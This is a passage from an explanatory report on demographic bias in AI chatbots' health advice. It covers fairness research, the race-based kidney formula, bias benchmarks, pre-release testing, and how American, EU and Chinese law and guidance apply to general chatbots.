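The available test doesn't show whether retrieval removes bias. *Trustworthiness of LLMs in Grading and Demographic Fairness in Medical RAG* tested GPT-4o Mini on 300 pairs of exam questions that differed in the patient's gender and 300 that differed in ethnicity. Accuracy rose from about 70% to the low or mid 70s when the model could consult textbooks or a medical reference library. There was no measurable gap between groups with retrieval, but there was none without it either, so the test couldn't show retrieval removing one. With 300 questions per version,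 a simple comparison has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the test could have missed a moderate bias in either condition.

### Should a model ignore identity?

All these remedies raise the question of whether the model should use what it knows about a patient's identity. One view is that it should ignore race and similar characteristics, because doctors have so often used them wrongly. The opposing view is that groups sometimes differ in their risk of disease, and that ignoring these differences makes the advice worse for some patients.

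Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, give mathematical support to the second view. They studied methods that remove all trace of group membership from a model's internal representation of a patient. The model must then predict illness equally often in every group, and the error rates of two groups must satisfy

error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ difference in how common the illness is.

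Suppose an illness affects 30% of group A and 10% of group B. A model that predicts it for 20% of each group will miss at least 10 of every 100 people in group A and wrongly flag at least 10 of every 100 in group B. These minimum error rates add up to 20 percentage points, the same as the gap between the two groups' rates of illness.

The experimental results matched the mathematics. On one non-medical dataset from the Netherlands, removing information about identity lowered the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one from 90% to 71%, and widened the gap in error rates between groups from 5 to 31 percentage points. A narrower method, which only made people with the same outcome look alike across groups, kept accuracy at 89% and reduced the gap to 3 points. This method needs reliable records of who is ill, which don't exist for conditions such as schizophrenia.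 The experiments used tables of data and chest X-rays, not chatbots, so they show that ignoring identity has a limit but don't measure how often chatbots reach it.

Correcting the kidney formula restored time that Black patients had lost on the transplant waiting list. The 2009 version multiplied the estimate of kidney function by 1.159 for Black patients, because Black participants in the underlying studies had more creatinine, a waste product, in their blood at the same measured kidney function. In the United States, adults can start to collect waiting time for a transplant when the estimate falls to 20. A Black patient with an estimate of 18 before the adjustment got a result of 20.9 and could not yet start. After specialists dropped race from the formula in 2021, the national transplant network told hospitals to restore the lost time. By early 2024, more than 14,000 Black patients had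 received credit, averaging about two years.

The new formula's developers found that it underestimates kidney function in Black patients and overestimates it in other patients, by about 4 units in each case. The old formula overestimated kidney function by about 4 units in Black patients and was nearly right for everyone else. An estimate that is too low can lead a doctor to reduce or withhold a useful drug. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, makes the estimate more accurate without using race.

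This suggests that a model giving health advice should ask for the medical fact that a group label stands for, such as a blood marker, a pregnancy or a family history of sickle cell disease. If the model has only the label, it should use the label only where current guidelines support doing so, and explain why, so that the patient or doctor can object.

### Tests built to find biased health advice

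Evaluators can easily miss such errors. In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024), Google researchers tested the company's medical model, Med-PaLM 2. When it recommended kidney formulas that include race over newer ones that do not, most raters reported no bias. Only one of five doctors and one of five health equity experts flagged its false claim that skin thickness differs between Black and White patients.

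EquityMedQA is a public collection of 4,619 questions designed to provoke biased answers. Some contain a prejudiced assumption, some concern tropical diseases, and others come in pairs that differ in the patient's identity or circumstances. Raters check whether an answer is inaccurate for some groups, leaves groups out, uses stereotypes, ignores social causes of poor health, accepts a biased assumption, or withholds information or care. These checks cover more than a counterfactual audit, which would miss a stereotype repeated to everyone.

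The study collected 17,099 ratings, and the results depended on who gave them. On one mixed set of questions, equity experts reported bias in 22% of answers and physicians in 8%. Members of the public reported it more often than either group, and younger people more often than older ones. But across EquityMedQA as a whole, the two expert groups reported bias at similar rates, 13% and 14%. Because there is no agreed right answer, a higher rate could mean that raters noticed more of the bias present or that they reported bias where there was none. A company that hired only physicians could still get a much lower figure than one that also asked equity experts or patients.

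HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, measures the general quality of answers to health questions. It contains 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians wrote the criteria that an AI grader uses to score the replies. One of its themes is health care in different parts of the world, but the benchmark does not compare matched patients who differ only in identity. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the safety report released with the model in August 2025, gives HealthBench results and, separately, results on a general test of social stereotypes. A model could do well on both tests and still send patients from one group to hospital less often than matched patients from another.

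### What a test before release should include

A useful test would run on the product as people will use it, including its hidden instructions, stored memories and retrieval. It would present matched cases, many of them ambiguous, with several kinds of identity cue, and repeat identical prompts to measure how much the answers vary by chance. Clinicians should set the acceptable answers in advance, so that the results show which group got worse advice. Some cases should also include added clinical findings that ought to change the answer, as in the children's triage audit.

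The developer should decide before testing how large a gap would be acceptable, and report how small a gap the test could detect. Ahmed and Sadka, in *Auditing Demographic Bias in Mistral*, found accuracy gaps of less than 4 points in a small open-weight model, and calculated that their test could reliably detect only gaps of about 6 points or more.

Suppose a hospital will tolerate a gap of up to 3 percentage points between men's and women's admission rates. In the earlier invented example with 1,000 pairs, a model admitted men 2 points more often than women, with a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 4.1. The model fails because the true gap could exceed 3 points. With 10,000 pairs and the same percentages, the interval would run from about 1.3 to 2.7. This would be strong evidence of bias, since the interval excludes zero, but the model would pass because the whole interval is below 3 points.

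Developers should test a remedy with at least one measure they did not use to choose it. In *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree*, Islam (2026) edited AI-written climate messages to reduce differences between versions for different audiences. Shrinking the gap on one measure of persuasive language increased the differences in tone and framing measured by two separate LLM judges. The same could happen with health advice if a developer adjusted a model until its referral rates matched across groups but never checked whether its explanations had become less clear for one of them.

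Developers also need new test questions, since a model can learn the published ones. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes a set of 415 bias tests that combines items physicians selected from a public dataset with 111 new scenarios written by three clinicians. The tests change the patient's identity, vary the wording, and are designed to trigger errors of judgement. Developers would need to test again after updating the model or its instructions.

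Companies currently decide which tests to run on their own models before release, and university and hospital researchers usually test the products afterwards. The independent test of ChatGPT Health, for example, began only after its launch. Tools reviewed by a regulator may not have been tested for bias either. The review by Omar and colleagues cites a survey of FDA-approved AI tools for clinical decisions, which found that none had included an evaluation of bias between patient groups.

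## Ethical guidelines and law

As of December 2026, neither US federal law nor EU law specifically requires companies to test a general chatbot's health advice for bias between groups of patients. The most detailed rules apply to hospitals, medical devices and products sold as therapy, but most people who ask AI about health use a general chatbot. International and professional guidelines do cover general chatbots, but companies are not legally required to follow them.

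### What the guidelines ask for

The broadest guidance is *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health*, which the World Health Organization (WHO) first published in January 2024. It concerns large multimodal models, which are LLMs that can also work with material such as images. It covers general-purpose models that people use for health, even if the developer did not design them for that. A developer who doesn't want such use could block health questions or attach a clear warning to the answers.

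To reduce bias, the World Health Organization (WHO) asks developers to train models on data that reflect the people who will use them. It asks governments to require impact assessments, and to have independent auditors check the assessments before and after a model's release and publish results by age, race or disability. The guidance is not binding, and WHO's expert group took no position on whether a regulator should assess every general model. The group noted that only the largest companies might be able to meet the standards.

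The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) deals with mental health and covers general chatbots such as ChatGPT. The association warned people not to use them in place of a qualified professional, according to the University of Minnesota's *APA Health Advisory Warns Against Generative AI Chatbots for Mental Health Care*. The association also wants companies to protect users from harms that include algorithmic bias. The advisory is not binding, so companies face no penalty for disregarding it.

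In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published voluntary guidance for hospitals. They advise each hospital to find out whether an AI tool's maker tested it for bias and on patients like the hospital's, and to keep monitoring the tool once it is in use. The guidance applies to a general chatbot only where a hospital uses one.

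WHO goes furthest on consulting the people affected. It wants patients and vulnerable groups to take part from early in the design, and suggests "human oversight colleges" that include patients' representatives. WHO's *Towards responsible AI for mental health and well-being* (2026) reports that participants in a WHO-supported workshop in January 2026 similarly wanted people with lived experience, including young people, to help design any tool used for mental health support. They also wanted governments and companies to address all generative AI, because many people in distress use tools that nobody designed or tested for mental health support.

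WHO and the hospital guidance both call for test evidence about the patients a tool will serve, but neither specifies how large a gap between groups is acceptable. Both also favour disclosure, but telling patients that a machine wrote the advice doesn't tell them whether the advice is worse for people like them. To know that, they would need the results by group that WHO wants auditors to publish.

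Human oversight is the hardest recommendation to apply to a chatbot at home, because a person who asks a chatbot when no doctor is available has no one to review its advice. A hospital can have a doctor review the advice, though the crisis hotline experiment suggests this safeguard is imperfect, since clinicians followed biased recommendations.

### Which laws reach a chatbot

The table compares five laws. The last column concerns a person who asks a general chatbot about their health at home.

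| Law | Requirement on bias | Who must comply | Does it reach the chatbot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1557 rule (United States) | No discrimination through decision tools, and reasonable efforts to find and reduce the risk | Health programmes with federal funding | Generally not |
| Medical device law (United States) | Evidence of safety and effectiveness; draft guidance recommends results by subgroup | Makers of medical devices | Generally not, if the company makes no medical claims |
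| AI therapy law (Illinois) | None specifically | Anyone who offers therapy in the state | Probably not, unless the company presents it as therapy |
| AI Act, high-risk duties (EU) | Representative data and checks for bias | Mainly providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Probably not, unless the company intends it for medical use |
| Generative AI measures (China) | Effective steps to prevent discrimination, including by health | Companies that offer generative AI to the public | Yes |

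### The American rule on decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in federally funded health programmes. A 2024 rule applies this to "patient care decision support tools". AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* reproduces the text of the rule. A covered organisation must not discriminate through such tools. It must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, sex or another protected characteristic, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of them.

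*Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) Office for Civil Rights, which enforces the rule, explains what counts as reasonable. The office expects more from a large hospital with an IT department than from a small practice. A hospital might ask the vendor which inputs a tool uses, or test whether its output changes with the patient's race (a simple counterfactual audit). To reduce the risk of discrimination, it might let staff override the tool, audit it in real use or tell patients about it. The letter doesn't require any of these steps in particular. The general ban took effect in July 2024, and the duties to identify and reduce risks took effect in May 2025.

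*Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (eCFR, 2024) applies to any provider that receives payments from Medicare, the public insurance for older people (DLA Piper, 2024). The only tools it covers are those that a covered organisation uses to support clinical decisions. A hospital's duties therefore apply when one of its doctors asks ChatGPT about a patient, but generally not when the patient asks the same question at home.

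The rule's list of protected characteristics covers only some of those that audits have found to affect AI advice. Disability includes mental impairments that substantially limit a person's life, so giving someone worse advice because they have schizophrenia could count as discrimination. The list does not include homelessness or low income, although both have changed models' recommendations.

The duty to look for risky tools is also hard to apply to LLMs because it depends on a tool's inputs. A kidney formula has a field for race, whereas a chatbot receives free text. A note that describes the patient as Black arguably contains an input that measures race, but dialect or a phrase showing that an earlier clinician doubted the patient is harder to classify. DLA Piper notes that the rule does not directly address implicit bias. The cost-based risk score did not use race, so the duty to examine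 it would have applied only if it used another covered trait, such as age or sex, but the general ban on discrimination would have applied regardless.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

A federal court in Mississippi struck out parts of the 2024 rule in October 2025. The Federal Register (2026), the government's official journal, published a notice in June that the rule's gender identity provisions are void to the extent that they treat gender identity discrimination as sex discrimination. The rest of the rule remains in force, so a hospital still has to consider whether a tool treats women worse than men. HHS will not enforce the void provisions, however, including against a tool that treats transgender patients worse. Audits have found both more and less frequent mental health referral for Black transgender women.

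The second change concerns disparate impact, where a practice unintentionally harms one group more than another. On July 23, 2026, HHS announced that it would no longer hold organisations liable for disparate impact under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, the law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. It will still consider statistical gaps as evidence of intentional discrimination.

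The removal of disparate impact provisions from HHS's Title VI regulations matters because AI bias is rarely intentional. Under the old regulations, HHS could have investigated a hospital whose triage chatbot rated Black patients as less urgent than White patients with the same symptoms, even if nobody at the hospital or the chatbot company intended it. HHS now needs evidence of intent. Continuing to use the chatbot after an audit revealed the disparity may not be enough, because American courts usually ask whether someone acted because of race, not merely despite the effect on a racial group. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026), from an association of care providers for older people, notes that the Supreme Court had already ruled out private lawsuits over disparate impact under Title VI, so patients can't sue on that basis either.

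It is less clear whether Section 1557 still covers unintentional bias. LeadingAge stresses that the new rule changes only Title VI, and the Milbank Memorial Fund's *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI of the 1964 Civil Rights Act* argues that Section 1557 was built on a disparate-impact model. But Section 1557 borrows its prohibited grounds from Title VI and similar laws, so a hospital could argue that the narrower reading of Title VI also applies to Section 1557. Until a court decides, the duty to make reasonable efforts is probably the safer basis for action, because it applies before anyone has proved discrimination.

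### Pressure against some corrections

Federal policy also makes some remedies legally riskier. Executive Order 14281, from April 2025, set out to end disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". HHS said its old regulations had encouraged organisations to balance outcomes by race to avoid trouble with regulators. According to LeadingAge, the provisions HHS removed include one that let an organisation give special consideration to race to reach groups it was not serving adequately.

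The legal risk of correcting a bias depends on how the developer does it. Training a risk score to predict illness instead of cost uses no information about race, so it should be relatively safe. Setting a lower admission threshold for Black patients might achieve a similar result, but it treats individuals differently by race, and HHS could regard that as intentional discrimination.

Two other executive orders concern AI specifically. One from July 2025 tells federal agencies to buy only LLMs that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality, and presents diversity, equity and inclusion as a threat to both. It binds agencies and, through their contracts, the companies that sell to them. The other, from December 2025, says Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination may force models to give false results. It directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court,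 but an executive order can't cancel a state law by itself.

The objection about false results applies most strongly to a correction that forces equal referral rates when one group really is ill more often. It hardly applies to removing a false claim about Black patients' skin, because removing it makes the model more accurate.

### Medical devices, wellness products and AI therapy

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Federal law excludes software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle. It also excludes some software that advises clinicians, if they can check the basis of the advice themselves. This second exclusion doesn't cover software that advises patients.

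How a company describes its product therefore strongly affects whether it is regulated as a medical device. OpenAI's disclaimer that ChatGPT Health isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment helps keep it from being regulated as one. Two chatbots could give the same advice about chest pain and face different rules because their makers describe them differently. Even for devices, the FDA sets no general limit on the gap in performance between groups. In a January 2025 draft guidance, it recommends that makers of AI devices report results for subgroups.

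State laws on AI therapy make a similar distinction. The Illinois law of August 2025 bars companies from offering or advertising therapy by AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for administrative work and, with the client's consent, for some other support, but they may not let it make therapeutic decisions by itself or communicate with clients as a therapist. Each violation can cost up to $10,000. The law exempts self-help material that isn't presented as therapy, so a general chatbot that discusses depression probably falls outside it. The law doesn't mention bias, though it would also prevent biased advice from the products it bans.

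Utah chose to regulate mental health chatbots instead of banning them. Companies must tell users that they are talking to an AI system, and they gain some legal protection if they follow a written safety policy that includes measures to prevent discriminatory treatment of users. This gives companies a reason to consider bias, but the law doesn't specify a test for it.

### The European Union and China

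The EU's AI Act sets the most specific duties on bias. Providers of high-risk systems must use training and test data that are sufficiently representative of the people concerned, examine the data for biases that could harm health or lead to discrimination, and take steps to correct them. They must design the system so that a person can oversee it. If the system keeps learning after release, they must also limit the risk that its biased outputs become its future inputs, as could happen with AI-written clinical notes.

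None of these duties applies yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists by name, including the triage of emergency patients, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices that already need an outside assessment. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on the purpose its provider states, so a general chatbot doesn't become high-risk merely because people describe their symptoms to it. Medical device law still applies, and since August 2026 chatbots have had to make clear that they are AI.

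European data protection law may already have affected which AI health tools patients can use. When Barnhart (2026) described ChatGPT Health in *Solidarity or Segregation?*, OpenAI was not offering it in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, partly because of strict data rules. People there could still ask ordinary ChatGPT the same questions, so the rules restricted the use of medical records more than they restricted advice.

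China regulates general chatbots directly. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies to take effective steps against discrimination when they choose training data, build a model and offer it to the public. The grounds include ethnicity, sex, age, occupation and health, so the measures seem to cover stigma against an illness as well as bias between social groups. In its guidance, WHO expected that officials would not apply the data requirements strictly.

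Liu and colleagues tested three Chinese models, and their results give a rough idea of what such a rule does not cover. Insurance affected the models' referral advice much more than ethnicity did, and it is not one of the grounds the measures name. This does not show that the rule reduced ethnic bias, because nobody ran the same test on models from before 2023.

### Enforcement and effects on practice

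There is little sign that regulators have enforced the American rule on decision tools against biased AI. The examples in the 2025 letter from HHS are hypothetical, and neither its June 2026 notice nor its July announcement mentions a case about an AI tool. The American College of Radiology wrote in 2025, shortly before the new duties began, that HHS's enforcement plans had become less clear because it had reorganised and removed several online compliance resources. The EU duties have not started, so regulators cannot yet enforce them.

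Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, analysed a national survey from 2023. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had checked it for bias. The survey predates both the Section 1557 rule and the Joint Commission's guidance, so a comparable later survey could show whether more hospitals now check their models. Researchers would still need to find out whether the checks led hospitals to change or drop a tool.

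The clearest change in practice so far came from kidney specialists and the national transplant network, who corrected the race-based kidney formula and its effect on waiting times before the duties under Section 1557 began. The network controlled the waiting list and could identify the patients affected, but no regulator can currently identify the people who got biased advice from a chatbot.

The Illinois law quickly changed how some therapy apps operated, though not necessarily as legislators hoped. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that some apps had blocked users in states with bans. One of them, Ash, told people in Illinois that the law had banned apps like it while leaving general chatbots unregulated. Ash has a business interest in opposing the law, but its description of the law's scope is broadly right. Some users may have moved from an app designed for mental health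 to a general chatbot.

### Should access to human care come first?

Barnhart and three co-authors argue that regulating the tools is not enough. ChatGPT Health does not make insurance cheaper, create appointments or bring doctors to rural areas, yet it can look like a solution to all three problems. If politicians then feel less pressure to fund clinics, richer patients will see doctors who use AI and poorer patients will have only the chatbot. They call the distance between this outcome and shared responsibility for health care a "solidarity gap".

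The paper's main proposal is to make fair access to human care the baseline, so that nobody needs a chatbot as a last resort. It calls for affordable coverage for everyone, mobile clinics and mandatory rural training for medical students. Meanwhile, it recommends that companies and health services connect chatbots to human services that can take over. It also recommends that nobody use ChatGPT Health for triage until it reaches an agreed level of accuracy, and that evaluators judge such tools by whether fewer people go without care, not by how much people use them. A levy on companies' commercial gains could help pay for clinics.

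The need for care is well documented. The paper notes that more than 150 rural hospitals have closed or ended inpatient services since 2010, and cites an estimate that 4.8 million more Americans would be uninsured in 2026 if insurance subsidies lapsed, which they did. The effect of chatbots on politics is a prediction, and the paper acknowledges this by separating established facts from anticipated risks. It also warns that someone who can't afford a drug may ask a chatbot what happens after a missed dose and feel reassured by the answer. But that person might have missed the dose anyway, and accurate information could also persuade them to seek help.

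Strict limits could also harm people who have no other source of help. The psychologists' advisory itself attributes the use of chatbots partly to a shortage of providers and to a system that leaves many uninsured people without options. The American Hospital Association raised a related concern about the proposed Section 1557 rule, asking that beneficial algorithms "not be over-deterred".

The dispute depends partly on what people would do without the chatbot. Let c, a and n be the chance of a good decision with a clinician, with AI advice and with neither, and let s be the share of chatbot users who would see a clinician if they lost the chatbot. If c is greater than n, a ban improves the group's decisions when

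s > (a − n) / (c − n).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people make good decisions 90% of the time with a clinician, 70% with a chatbot and 50% alone. Banning the chatbot then helps a group only if more than half of its members would see a clinician instead.

| Group of chatbot users | Would see a clinician without it | Good decisions with the chatbot | Good decisions after a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
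| Good access to care | 80% | 70% | 82% |
| Poor access to care | 20% | 70% | 58% |

The ban helps the first group, harms the second and opens a gap of 24 percentage points. If the chatbot is biased and people with poor access decide well only 55% of the time when they use it, the threshold for that group falls to 12.5%, and a ban would raise its share of good decisions to 58%. The worse a chatbot's advice is for people without care in particular, the weaker the case for keeping it available to them. This is a reason to require results by group before choosing between a ban and open access.

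These calculations treat access to clinicians as fixed. Barnhart and colleagues want to expand that access, and if more people in the second group could see a clinician, losing the chatbot would harm them less. But new clinics take years to build, and people are already asking chatbots for advice. The psychologists' association seems to have accepted this. In June 2026 it published a guide for patients, which the medical reference service epocrates (2026) describes as the field's first attempt to offer usable rules instead of blanket warnings.
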